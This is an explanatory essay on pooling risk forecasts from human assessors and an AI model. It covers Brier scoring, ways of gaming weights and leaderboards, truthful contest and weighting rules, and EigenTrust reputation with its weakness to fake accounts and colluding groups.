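Luck can inflate the top score even when nobody cheats. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (*SOTA or Luck?*, 2026) studied a ranking of 173 AI systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. The two leaders tied at 79.2%, and they estimated that 0.9 percentage points of that score came from selecting the highest of many noisy scores. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

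Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation by repeatedly drawing a smaller random set of tasks, ranking the systems again, and measuring how much higher the winner scores on that set than on the full one. They then scale the result to the full number of tasks. A simpler defence for a forecasting organiser is to score the leaders again on new questions. The attacker's perfect account would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the next ten right.

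### Easy questions and copied forecasts

A single account can also build a good record by answering only easy questions. Someone who forecasts 1% for events that have a 1% chance can expect a mean Brier score of about 0.01, which gives them ten times the engineer's weight under inverse-Brier weighting. Subtracting the average score on each question, as described earlier, removes most of this advantage. So does treating a skipped question as if the assessor had repeated the pool's forecast.

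Neither remedy is enough if participants can choose the questions. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examined language model rankings based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. A company could raise its model's rank by submitting prompts that suit it, voting strategically, or entering irrelevant extra models. Each method could lift a model by up to 15 to 20 places, and all three together by up to 45. Those rankings use votes rather than outcomes, but an AI company that writes the questions for its own reviewers would have the same opportunity to pick ones that suit it. The organiser should therefore choose the questions and require everyone to answer most of them.

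Subtracting the average score still leaves copying. For any group with equal weights, and whatever the outcome,

average of the members' Brier scores − Brier score of the linear pool = variance of the members' forecasts

The variance is never negative, so someone who repeats the pool's forecast always does at least as well as the average member. With the panel's forecasts of 2%, 5% and 30%, a copier who says 12.3% beats the average by 0.016 whether or not the attack happens. Chen, Devanur and colleagues found in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that betting schemes like Lambert's have this flaw, because any bet within a certain range is sure to make money.

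Comparing each assessor with the pool of everyone else's forecasts, instead of with their average score, removes any gain from copying. Contribution weights already work roughly this way, and private first-round estimates, as in the IDEA protocol, leave nothing to copy. Copying is harder to rule out with AI systems. Paleka and colleagues point out that many test questions come from public forecasting sites, so a model may have been trained on human forecasts or found them by searching. A model that matches human forecasters may therefore just be repeating their forecasts.

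### Starting again under a new name

An assessor with a bad record can abandon it and open a new account. After 20 questions, the reviewer's total Brier score is 5 and the exponential rule gives the reviewer 12% of the weight. If the reviewer returned under a new name and the organiser started the new account at zero, it would get 63%. The new account would outweigh the engineer, despite the engineer's good record, because every answered question adds to a forecaster's total.

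The organiser could instead assume that newcomers would have matched the pool on all the questions they missed. That is fairer, but anyone whose record is worse than the pool's still gains by starting again. Shrinkage toward equal weights has a similar problem, because the reviewer's weight would rise from 23% to roughly a third if they returned under a new identity.

A newcomer must start with no more weight than the worst established assessor, or assessors with bad records will be tempted to rejoin under new accounts. This disadvantages honest newcomers, who may know a lot but have to wait before their estimates carry weight. An organiser can avoid this trade-off by verifying identities, which is easier on a panel of named lab staff and outside reviewers than on a public website.

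### Why the Brier score rewards honesty and a prize does not

In each of these attacks, an assessor tries to look better than their forecasts deserve. Even skilled assessors may misreport, depending on what they get for a good score. Suppose an assessor believes that the probability of an event is q but reports p. The Brier score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

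The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report. The second is the penalty for lying, which is zero only if p = q. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

This keeps people honest only if they care about nothing but their expected score, and most forecasters compete for something else, such as a prize, a rank or influence over the pool. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who put an event at 80% and 90% and compete for one prize. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, so by their own estimate they have a 20% chance of winning. Reporting 95% instead raises that chance to 80%, because they then win if the event happens.

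The best forecaster may even have no chance of winning with an honest forecast. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the true probability is 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can win only by saying 0% or 100%.

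People do act on these incentives. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to forecast college basketball games, told the organisers afterwards about modelling the games and the other competitors' likely entries, then searching for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish. The Good Judgment Project also rewarded rank, since only the top 2% became superforecasters.

Assessors who want influence also have a reason to misreport, though a weaker one. Suppose three assessors start with equal exponential weights, with η = 1/2. One believes an event has a 50% chance, and the other two say 0%. If the event happens, the other two lose a lot of weight, so a good score is worth more to the first assessor in that case. The first assessor therefore maximises expected weight by reporting about 54% rather than the honest 50%, though the gain is only about a hundredth of a percentage point of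 weight.

### A contest that rewards honest forecasts

Witkowski and colleagues proved that a contest cannot always make honesty strictly better than misreporting unless it picks the winner partly by chance. Without chance, a forecaster's report determines only which outcomes make them win. A fixed number of yes/no questions allows finitely many sets of winning outcomes but infinitely many possible reports, so at least two different reports must make the forecaster win in exactly the same cases. A forecaster who believes one of them has the same chance of winning if they submit the other.

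Their solution is a lottery. For a single question with n forecasters, each one wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (average Brier score of the others − own Brier score)

These probabilities always add up to 1 and are never negative. A forecaster can't control the others' scores, so they can improve their chance of winning only by lowering their own expected Brier score, which means reporting honestly. In the 80% and 90% example, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning if they say 80%, and 49.4% if they say 95%.

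The drawback is that skill barely affects the result. On a single question, the best of 100 forecasters has at most a 2% chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no truthful contest between two forecasters on one question can favour the better forecaster more than theirs does. For multiple questions, they hold a lottery for each and award the prize to whoever wins the most. A better chance of winning any one lottery means a better chance of winning the prize, so forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, as long as news about one question doesn't change anyone's beliefs about the others.

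By Frongillo and colleagues' formula, the lotteries need up to about 444,000 questions to pick, with 95% confidence, a forecaster from a group of 100 whose expected Brier score is within 0.1 of the best. A random draw using exponential weights needs up to about 166,000. These are worst-case guarantees, and a real contest would probably need far fewer, but an AI risk panel may have only 20 questions.

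The lottery also rewards opening extra accounts. If three assessors are equally accurate and one of them opens a second account, that assessor's chance of winning rises from a third to a half.

### Truthful weights

A panel organiser usually wants weights, not a winner. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, adapted Lambert's betting scheme for this purpose. After each question,

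new weight = old weight × (1 − η × (own Brier score − weighted average Brier score))

Under this rule, each assessor in effect bets a fraction η of their weight on their forecast. Weight only moves between assessors, so the total stays at 1 and the rule avoids the division by total weight that distorts reports under exponential weights. An assessor's new weight is a linear function of their own Brier score, and they can't affect the others' scores, so reporting honestly gives them the highest expected weight. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) makes the same argument for any rule that changes weights linearly.

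If the forecasters started with equal weights, η were 1/2 and no cyberattack occurred, the engineer's and the AI model's weights would each rise to 33.8% and the reviewer's would fall to 32.3%.

The guarantee is weaker than for exponential weights. Over T questions with K assessors, and with η set to suit T, the expected total score exceeds the best assessor's by at most 2√(T ln K). For three assessors and 1,000 questions, this bound is 66, compared with 2.2 for exponential weights. For 20 questions, the bound is 9.4, which is useless because always answering 50% gives a total score of 5.

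In practice the loss may be small. Freeman and colleagues tested the rule on forecasts of American football games from a public contest, where about 300 people had predicted all 267 games of a season. It did almost as well as a standard rule of similar form that doesn't guarantee honesty, though exponential weights did better than both. But every rule was given the same forecasts, so the test couldn't show whether people would have forecast more honestly under the truthful rule.

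The proof also assumes that assessors care only about their weight after the next question. For assessors who plan further ahead, Frongillo and colleagues showed that exponential weights are approximately truthful if η is below 1/4. Any report further than 4η from an assessor's belief is always worse for them than some closer report. At η = 0.01, this keeps reports within four percentage points of beliefs, but the weights respond very slowly to new scores.

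*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) presents the first rule that makes honesty strictly the best strategy for assessors who plan ahead and still performs nearly as well as the best assessor in the long run. Each time the organiser needs a forecast, a computer picks one assessor at random for each past question and decides by lottery whether to give that assessor a penalty point. The probability of a point rises from 1/2 for a perfect Brier score to 3/4 for the worst possible one. The assessor with the fewest points supplies the forecast.

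Like the multi-question contest, this rule requires assessors to treat the questions as independent. Questions about AI are rarely independent, because one unexpectedly capable model can change a forecaster's view of benchmarks, cyberattacks and safeguards at once.

### Groups that coordinate their reports

A group of forecasters can improve their scores by agreeing on what to report, even when each one alone does best by being honest. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives an example with three forecasters who put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%. If they report honestly, their Brier scores add up to 0.62 if it rains and 1.22 if it doesn't. If they all say 60%, the totals are 0.48 and 1.08, which are 0.14 lower, and therefore better, in both cases. If the organiser pays for good scores, the forecasters can share the extra money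 so that each of them is better off.

A group of forecasters can game the score by all reporting the average of their forecasts, which works for the same reason as copying. This lowers the group's total score, where lower is better, by the number of members times the variance of their forecasts. Neyman and Roughgarden cite an earlier proof that every strictly proper score allows a trick like this whenever the members disagree.

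When forecasters collude, the organiser can't tell who is accurate or whether the panel ever disagreed. If the three cyberattack panelists all reported 12.3%, an organiser who weighted forecasts by inverse Brier score would get 12.3% instead of 8.4%, and all three panelists' records would change by the same amount.

To prevent it, Neyman and Roughgarden make each person's payment depend on the others' reports as well. With m forecasters, a simple version pays each one

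(m − 1)² × (Brier score of the others' average forecast) − own Brier score

Only the last term depends on the forecaster's own report, so honesty is still best for each person alone. To see what happens to a group, write eᵢ for forecaster i's error, the outcome minus the forecast, and E for the sum of everyone's errors. The payment is then

(E − eᵢ)² − eᵢ² = E × (E − 2eᵢ)

Adding this up over any group gives a total that depends on the members' forecasts only through their sum. The three rain forecasters therefore gain nothing by switching to 60%, since their forecasts add up to 180% either way. They could change the sum, but that raises their total payment for one outcome and lowers it for the other. No agreement can guarantee them a profit. (This version has an exception when all but two forecasters give an outcome zero probability, which an extra term removes.)

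The rule blocks only guaranteed profits, so forecasters can still collude to raise their expected payment. If all three believed that rain had a 90% chance, their expected total would be 0.81 if they reported honestly and 7.9 if they all said 1%. They would be paid almost nothing if it stayed dry, but a group that can accept that risk has a strong reason to lie. Neyman and Roughgarden define this weaker form of collusion separately and suggest it as a direction for further work.

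The payments also grow quickly with the size of the panel. With 20 forecasters, the multiplier (m − 1)² is 361. The method sets payments rather than weights, so it doesn't directly help an organiser whose assessors mainly want influence.

### The patient liar

An assessor can also forecast honestly for years and then lie on one important question. Suppose the engineer has earned 55% of the weight under the exponential rule and believes that the billion-dollar attack has a 12% chance. If the engineer reports 12%, the pooled estimate is 11.9%, above the regulator's limit of 10%. If the engineer reports 2%, the pooled estimate is 6.4%, and the company can release the model.

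By the formula for the penalty for lying, the engineer's expected Brier score worsens by (0.12 − 0.02)², or 0.01, on top of a total of 2.0. Even if the attack happens, the engineer's weight afterwards is 52% instead of 55%. If nobody ever settles the question, the lie does not affect the engineer's record.

Guarantees about total scores offer little protection against a bad forecast on a high-stakes AI risk question, because they count that question the same as one about a benchmark result. No single question can add more than 1 to the total, however much damage a bad forecast does.

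The truthful rules don't help either, because they make honesty the best way to gain influence, and the engineer already has influence and wants to use it. If the release is worth millions to the employer, a small loss of future weight won't matter. Hiding from assessors which question will decide something could help, but the company can't easily hide a pending release from its own staff. Using the median wouldn't help on this panel either, since it would fall from 12% to 5%.

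The organiser can reduce the damage by capping how far any one assessor can shift the pooled estimate. But if the cap rises with proven accuracy, an assessor who plans to lie later can raise their own cap by forecasting honestly for years.

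## How EigenTrust passes reputation from one assessor to another

Few claims about AI safety resolve soon enough to give assessors a useful track record, but assessors can still check one another's work. METR, for instance, could spot the miscounted survey response in Anthropic's report without waiting for an accident. Someone who has checked several reports this way forms an opinion of their writers and can state it as an endorsement.

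The organiser then needs to know how far to trust the endorser. EigenTrust weights each endorsement by the endorser's own reputation, a method called trust propagation. A few assessors the organiser knows can vouch for others, who vouch for others in turn, so a panel can include people the organiser has never tested.

### From dealings to endorsements

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes an algorithm meant to reduce the number of fake and corrupted files in peer-to-peer networks, where users' computers ("peers") send files directly to each other. A malicious peer can keep producing new bad files, so EigenTrust rates peers instead of files.

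Each peer i keeps count of its dealings with every other peer j. Its local trust in j is

sᵢⱼ = satisfactory dealings − unsatisfactory dealings

The algorithm sets negative values to zero and divides each of the rest by their total, which turns them into shares:

cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / (max(sᵢ₁, 0) + max(sᵢ₂, 0) + … + max(sᵢₙ, 0))

Suppose the outside reviewer has checked ten of the engineer's claims and found nine sound and one unsound, a balance of 8. The reviewer's balance for an auditor is 2, and for the AI model it is −3. Negative balances count as zero, so dividing each balance by the total of 10 gives 80% of the reviewer's endorsement to the engineer, 20% to the auditor and none to the AI model. This division gives every assessor the same total to hand out, so two conspirators can't give each other a local trust of a million.

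The shares lose some information. The AI model gets the same zero as someone the reviewer has never dealt with. A reviewer whose only positive balance is with one colleague, for a single sound claim, gives all their trust to that colleague. Subtracting wrong claims from right ones also favors assessors who make more claims. An assessor who was right 40 times out of 50 has a balance of 30, three times that of someone who was right ten times out of ten.

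### Repeating the update until it settles

A peer's reputation is the sum of the endorsements it receives, each multiplied by the endorser's reputation. The endorsers' reputations depend on endorsements too, so the algorithm starts from a guess and recalculates everyone's reputation until the numbers stop changing.

In this simple form, a group whose members endorse only one another would keep all the trust that ever reached it. Kamvar and colleagues prevent this with a pre-trusted set, the accounts that the scheme trusts from the start, before it counts any endorsements. Let pⱼ be an equal share for each member of that set and zero for everyone else, and let a be a constant between 0 and 1. The update is

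new tⱼ = (1 − a) × (c₁ⱼt₁ + c₂ⱼt₂ + … + cₙⱼtₙ) + a × pⱼ

If M is the table whose row i holds peer i's shares, the settled reputations satisfy t = (1 − a)Mᵀt + ap. These reputations form an eigenvector, which gives the algorithm its name. In every round, a fraction a of all the trust goes back to the pre-trusted set, regardless of who held it. If a peer has endorsed nobody, the algorithm uses p as its endorsements. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the reputations settled in fewer than ten rounds.

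PageRank, the method behind Google's original search engine, works in almost the same way. It models a web surfer who follows random links and occasionally jumps to a random page, and it ranks pages by how much time the surfer spends on each. In EigenTrust, the surfer moves from peer to peer, choosing each next peer in proportion to the current one's endorsements, and jumps back to the pre-trusted set with probability a. Boldi, Santini and Vigna, in *PageRank as a Function of the Damping Factor*, note that most people still use the original setting, which corresponds to a = 0.15, and that the choice is empirical. Basic PageRank spreads the jumps evenly over all pages, which in EigenTrust would give every new account some trust of its own.

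The starting guess doesn't matter if the surfer can eventually get from anyone to anyone else. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) shows that only one set of long-run shares is possible in that case. Each peer's share is 1 divided by the average number of steps the surfer takes to return to that peer, so the surfer visits a peer with a reputation of 0.02 every 50 steps on average.

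### A network of four assessors

Suppose a regulator trusts one auditor, A, from the start. The other assessors are the outside reviewer B, the company's engineer C and the AI model D. A splits its trust equally between B and C. B gives all its trust to A, and so does D. C gives 0.9 to A and 0.1 to D. With a = 0.2, the reputations develop like this:

| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
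| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.808 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.323 | 0.006 |
| Settled | 0.546 | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.017 |

The early rounds swing widely because almost all the trust passes from A to B and C and back. The third decimal settles after about 25 rounds, but algebra gives the same answer. B and C each end up with 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 times A's reputation, and D ends up with 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 times C's, which is 0.032 times A's. The four reputations add up to 1, so A's is 1/1.832, or 0.546.

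A would have a high reputation even without being pre-trusted, because everyone else endorses it. Its reputation falls only to 0.488 as a approaches zero. The choice of pre-trusted set matters far more for D. If the regulator had pre-trusted D instead of A, with the same endorsements, D's reputation would have been 0.214, about twelve times as high. Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted peers essential and suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers, but they leave the method of choosing to later research. On an AI risk panel, where companies, regulators and outside researchers distrust one another to some degree, this choice could be as contentious as the risk estimate.

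The organiser can use the reputations as weights in a linear pool. If the auditor puts the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack at 8%, and the others stick to their forecasts of 30%, 2% and 5%, the pooled forecast is 11.4%. This is above the regulator's limit of 10% and close to the 11.25% that equal weights would give.

### How EigenTrust did in simulations

Kamvar and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated networks in which up to 70% of peers were malicious. About 60 peers were honest, and in most tests three of these were pre-trusted. Honest peers sent a bad file 5% of the time by mistake. When choosing among the peers offering a file, a downloader had a 10% chance of picking one with no reputation. Otherwise, it picked a peer with probability proportional to reputation.

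| What the malicious peers did | Their share of the network | Result with EigenTrust |
|---|---|---|
| Sent only bad files, each acting alone | Up to 70% | About 10% of downloads were bad |
| Sent only bad files and endorsed one another | 40% | About 10% were bad, against 87% with random choice |
| Endorsed one another and sent some good files as camouflage | 27% | At most 28% were bad, when half their files were good |
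| Split into "spies", who sent good files, and partners, who sent only bad ones | 39% | 500 good files bought about 5,000 bad downloads, against 2,500 with camouflage |

These are good results against crude attacks, since honest mistakes account for about half of the remaining 10%. Much of this success depended on the pre-trusted peers. Without them, malicious peers sharply raised their reputations by endorsing one another.

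The spies gained the most from each good file they sent. They never sent a bad one, so nobody had a reason to distrust them, and they passed the trust they earned to their partners. The equivalent on a review panel would be a respected assessor who always does sound work but endorses colleagues whose work is unsound.

Kamvar and colleagues also describe an attack that EigenTrust does not address, in which a peer sends 99 good files for every one that carries a virus. Good files minus bad ones gives the peer a balance of 98 out of 100, so its reputation barely falls. The peer resembles the engineer who forecasts honestly for years and understates one important risk. A panel judging catastrophic risks has to worry most about rare, serious failures, whereas file sharers could tolerate a few bad files.

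The simulations assume that someone computes the reputations correctly. In the version without a central server, several peers compute each score and settle disagreements by majority vote, but a coordinated group of more than 40% of the network could corrupt the result. A panel organiser who computes the scores on one computer from a list of endorsements avoids this problem, but everyone then has to trust the organiser.

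### Being trusted and being accurate

A peer that downloads a file soon finds out whether it is genuine, so its endorsements are based on outcomes. An assessor who reads a safety review usually learns only whether it looks convincing. Reputations that EigenTrust calculates from endorsements of that kind measure who is trusted. The calculation doesn't use Brier scores, so the reviewer and the engineer in the example can both have a reputation of 0.218 even though their mean Brier scores were 0.25 and 0.10.

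EigenTrust also assumes that peers who send honest files are likely to report their opinions of others honestly. Even if good forecasters also report their opinions honestly, they may still be poor judges of other forecasters.

The available evidence suggests that experts' opinions of one another are a poor guide to accuracy. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) reports on six workshops with a total of 123 experts in medicine, biosecurity, ecology and related fields. Participants privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well they and each of their colleagues would do on factual questions, and then answered between five and ten of them. People's ratings of themselves correlated at 0.85 with the average rating from their peers, and the pattern held even where most participants were strangers who had introduced themselves in about a minute. But peer ratings did not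 significantly predict accuracy in any of the workshops.

Each workshop had at most 25 people, so only a strong correlation could have been statistically significant in any one of them. After discussion, the experts whom their peers rated more highly were somewhat more accurate in four of the six workshops. Across all six, weighted by size, the correlation between peer rating and accuracy was about 0.18, just short of statistical significance. Peer ratings may help predict accuracy, but a correlation of that size would explain only about 3% of the differences in accuracy.

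A study of forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, also found no clear difference in accuracy between people recommended by other participants and people recruited in other ways.

Trust propagation could make this problem harder to notice. If experts agree closely about who is good, EigenTrust will produce stable reputations that nearly everyone finds plausible, even if those reputations have little to do with accuracy.

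### Endorsements based on outcomes

An organiser can bring accuracy back in by requiring assessors to base their endorsements on resolved questions. For example, i's local trust in j could be

sᵢⱼ = sum of (0.25 − Brier score) over the resolved forecasts by j that i has checked

Assessor j therefore earns trust only by doing better than a constant answer of 50%. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

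Suppose the auditor adopts this rule and has checked the 20 resolved forecasts from both the engineer and the reviewer. The engineer's total is 20 × 0.15 = 3 and the reviewer's is 0, so all the auditor's trust now goes to the engineer. If the other endorsements don't change, the reputations become 0.536 for the auditor, 0.429 for the engineer, 0.034 for the AI model and zero for the reviewer. The pooled forecast falls from 11.4% to 5.3%, so the regulator would allow the release. The AI model's reputation doubles without any new evidence about it, because the engineer who endorses it has become more influential.

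The new weights have the usual weaknesses of accuracy weights, and the floor at zero adds another. An assessor whose total is far below zero loses no weight if it falls further, so they may gamble on extreme forecasts to bring it back above zero.

If all the assessors had checked the same forecasts, they would all give the same endorsements. Call the common shares wⱼ. The reputations then settle after a single round at

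tⱼ = (1 − a) × wⱼ + a × pⱼ

This is an ordinary accuracy weight mixed with some extra weight for the pre-trusted set, and the organiser could have calculated it directly from the scores. Propagation is useful when assessors have seen different outcomes. For example, an outside evaluator with access to a company's unpublished test results could use them to score forecasts by the company's engineers, and publish only the endorsements. The organiser would benefit from a record that the company won't release, but would have to trust the evaluator to report honestly.

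### How early popularity becomes reputation

People who can see existing reputations may follow them. Suppose two equally good reviewers start with one endorsement each. Newcomers arrive one at a time, and each endorses one of the two with probability equal to that reviewer's share of the endorsements so far. This process is Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball at random from an urn that starts with one red and one black ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats.

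The first newcomer chooses either reviewer with probability 1/2. The second follows the first with probability 2/3. After two newcomers, the chance that both chose the first reviewer is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, the chance that both chose the second is also 1/3, and so is the chance of a split. The same holds for any number of newcomers n. A particular sequence in which k of them choose the first reviewer has probability

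k! × (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

and there are n!/(k! × (n − k)!) such sequences, so every value of k from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n + 1).

In the long run, the first reviewer's share of endorsements is therefore equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. It has a one-in-ten chance of ending above 90% and the same chance of ending below 10%, so there is a one-in-five chance that one of two equally good reviewers ends up with more than 90% of the endorsements. Because the share settles, the result looks like a stable judgement of quality. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* notes that researchers in many fields have rediscovered this effect, and that economists call it "lock-in".

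Stronger imitation makes the outcome more extreme. If each newcomer asks three randomly chosen earlier endorsers and follows the majority, one reviewer eventually gets nearly all the endorsements. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) describes the general rule. If options attract endorsements far more than in proportion to their popularity (for example, in proportion to its square), only one option keeps gaining them, but if they attract clearly less than in proportion (for example, in proportion to its square root), the shares even out.

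Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network of 20 honest peers. When everyone downloaded from the most trusted peer available, one peer, a different one in each run, was on its way to supplying nearly every file it had. When downloaders chose in proportion to reputation, the same peer supplied only 8% of files.

### Do people follow existing ratings?

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested whether earlier ratings influence later ones on a news website where users rate each other's comments. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive an extra positive rating, a negative rating or no added rating. A single positive rating made the next viewer 32% more likely to rate the comment positively and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Users largely corrected the false negative ratings.

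Because the ratings were random, the quality of the comments cannot explain the difference. MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports that the effect appeared for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not for those on economics or IT. The effect may therefore be weaker among experts judging technical work.

Endorsing a person can also lead others to endorse them. Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, gave awards called barnstars to randomly chosen contributors from Wikipedia's most productive 1%. Recipients became six times more likely to receive further barnstars from other users. They also became 60% more productive, so their extra work may explain some of the later awards.

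Other results suggest that real snowballing is weaker than in the urn, where a bigger head start always helps. Lab Manager's *Study Shows Success Breeds Success* describes experiments with funding, awards, product reviews and petitions in which larger initial boosts did not lead to greater success. A later experiment on petitions, *Success breeds success in collective political behavior*, found that more early signatures attracted more later ones, but the effect was small.

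Quality also limits how much popularity depends on luck. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Salganik and colleagues in which people chose among unknown songs in eight separate "worlds", each showing how often its own members had downloaded every song. Haldar, in *The difference between a herd and a crowd*, reports that a song's success varied much more between these worlds than when the counts were hidden. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. A reputation scheme with visible scores would probably behave similarly, identifying very bad assessors but ranking middling ones partly by luck.

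### Hidden scores, independent judgement and decay

The most direct remedy is to hide reputations until everyone has submitted their endorsements. When ten newcomers choose between the two equally good reviewers, the chance that at least nine back the same one is 36% if they imitate earlier newcomers as in the urn, but 2% if they decide privately and independently.

Where scores must stay visible, it helps if some newcomers ignore them. Suppose a fraction e of newcomers judge for themselves and choose the first reviewer with probability q, while the others imitate. The first reviewer's share x can settle only where

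(1 − e) × x + e × q = x

which means x = q. Even a few independent judges therefore pull the share towards what they think of the two reviewers. The trouble is how long this takes. With e at 10%, halving an undeserved lead takes about a thousand times as many endorsements as the reviewers already have.

An undeserved lead shrinks faster if old endorsements lose weight. When Kamvar and colleagues wrote about eBay, the auction site counted only the last six months of ratings. If each new endorsement reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 1%, and 10% of newcomers judge independently, an undeserved lead halves after about 700 newcomers, however long the scheme has been running. Decay works only if some newcomers judge independently. If they all imitate earlier endorsements, chance shifts in the recent ones continue until one reviewer has nearly all the endorsement weight.

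An easier way to keep one reviewer from dominating is to start both with more endorsements. If each began with ten instead of one, the chance that either would end with more than 90% of all endorsements would fall from one in five to less than one in 100,000. An organiser could give every new assessor ten endorsements, but anyone able to open extra accounts would collect another ten with each account.

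An AI risk panel will rarely see 700 newcomers, so private endorsements are the most practical of these remedies, but they can't remove the popularity assessors already have. The experts in Burgman and colleagues' workshops formed nearly the same opinions of one another after a one-minute introduction, without seeing any scores.

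## How fake accounts and coordinated groups defeat trust propagation

Private endorsements stop newcomers from imitating one another, but one party can still endorse itself under several names. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011) describes three threats to reputation schemes: dishonest ratings, fresh starts under a new name, and sybils (multiple accounts run by one party).

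*A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) distinguishes attacks on the formula that turns ratings into scores from attacks on the computers that apply it and the channels that deliver the results. An organiser who runs EigenTrust on one computer has to worry mainly about the formula. EigenTrust's formula counts negative balances as zero, so an attacker gains nothing by inventing complaints about an honest assessor. But this also means honest assessors can't use complaints to warn the organiser about a suspicious account.

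### Why fake accounts are hard to keep out

The term "sybil attack" comes from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which argued that no large open network can keep out fake accounts without a trusted authority to check identities. Without one, an organiser can only test new accounts directly or rely on existing accounts to vouch for them.

A direct test must be a task that one party cannot do twice at once. For computers, it can be a puzzle that takes many guesses to solve and one step to check. An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can solve 50 puzzles at once and pass as 50 participants. The organiser must test everyone at the same time, or the attacker can solve one puzzle after another on the same machine and open any number of accounts. On a review panel, the test might be a sample safety review due the same afternoon, and a company with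 50 analysts could hand in 50 reviews.

Letting existing members admit new ones makes the problem worse. Suppose a panel admits anyone whom three members vouch for. An attacker who gets three accounts in can use them to admit any number of others. Even an attacker who can pass only one test at a time can get many accounts in if members test newcomers at different times. If 60 honest members each choose their own day for testing, the attacker can show one fake account to three of them, another to the next three, and so on. Three honest members then vouch for each fake, and the attacker ends up with 20 accounts.

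Douceur shows that ruling all this out would require participants to have nearly equal resources, everyone to test every account at the same time, and the number of vouchers required to exceed the number of attackers. Large networks don't meet these conditions. *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) still attributes their vulnerability to the lack of admission control and of any trusted authority.

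The organiser could charge for each account instead. Traupman (2007), in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, doubts that a fee could deter cheats without driving away honest users. The problem is worse for AI risk, because a company with a release worth millions of dollars could easily pay any fee an independent researcher could afford.

### A second account for the AI model

EigenTrust's pre-trusted set is meant to make fake accounts harmless, because trust enters the network only through that set. In the network of four assessors, with the auditor A pre-trusted and a = 0.2, the AI model D had a reputation of only 0.017. All of it came from the engineer C, who gave D a tenth of their endorsement.

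Now suppose the company running D opens another account, E. D stops endorsing A and endorses only E, and E endorses only D. Their reputations settle where

E = 0.8 × D

D = 0.8 × (0.1 × C + E)

Substituting E into the equation for D gives D = 0.08C/0.36, or 0.22 times C's reputation. The full solution is 0.510 for A, 0.204 each for B and C, 0.045 for D and 0.036 for E. D's reputation has risen from 0.017 to 0.045, and D and E together hold 0.082, although nobody else has changed an endorsement. Trust that used to flow from D back to A now circulates between D and E, and only 20% of it returns to A each round.

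The same reasoning covers any closed group, meaning one whose members endorse only one another. Let T be the group's total reputation. Let F be the trust that flows in from outside, found by multiplying each outsider's reputation by the share of their endorsement that goes to the group. If nobody in the group is pre-trusted, then

T = (1 − a) × (F + T), so T = F × (1 − a)/a

With a = 0.2 the multiplier is 4. The pair receives 10% of C's 0.204, which is 0.0204, and four times that is 0.082.

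The formula does not depend on the number of accounts, so a thousand fakes behind D would together hold the same 0.082. To gain more, the attacker has to mislead honest assessors. Because D and E hold so little, the pooled forecast of a billion-dollar cyberattack falls only from 11.4% to 11.0%, assuming E repeats D's 5%. But suppose D also impresses the reviewer, who now gives it half of their endorsement. If D does not collude and endorses only A, it gets a reputation of 0.096, and the pooled forecast is 10.9%. If D and E endorse only each other, they together hold 0.348, D has a higher reputation than either the reviewer or the engineer, and the pooled forecast falls to 9.3%, below the regulator's limit of 10%.

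The inflow rule helps reconcile two sets of simulations. Kamvar and colleagues found that malicious peers gained little from endorsing one another, but in the main test of this, those peers sent only bad files, so hardly any honest peers endorsed them and they had little trust to multiply. Traupman simulated an online market where attackers exchanged good ratings with fake accounts they had set up. One fake account measurably raised an attacker's score, and 50 fakes more than doubled it. More fakes helped, probably because the attackers had also endorsed real trading partners, and each extra fake reduced those partners' share.

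Traupman's remedy is to compare each user's score with the best score among users who have received the same number of ratings. An attacker who adds fake ratings then has to meet a higher standard, and in the simulations this removed the gain for attackers outside the pre-trusted set.

A pre-trusted set does at least keep out fakes that nobody endorses. Without one, the organiser might spread the initial trust evenly over all accounts, as basic PageRank does with web pages. If a closed group starts with a share p of the initial trust, its total becomes

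T = p + F × (1 − a)/a

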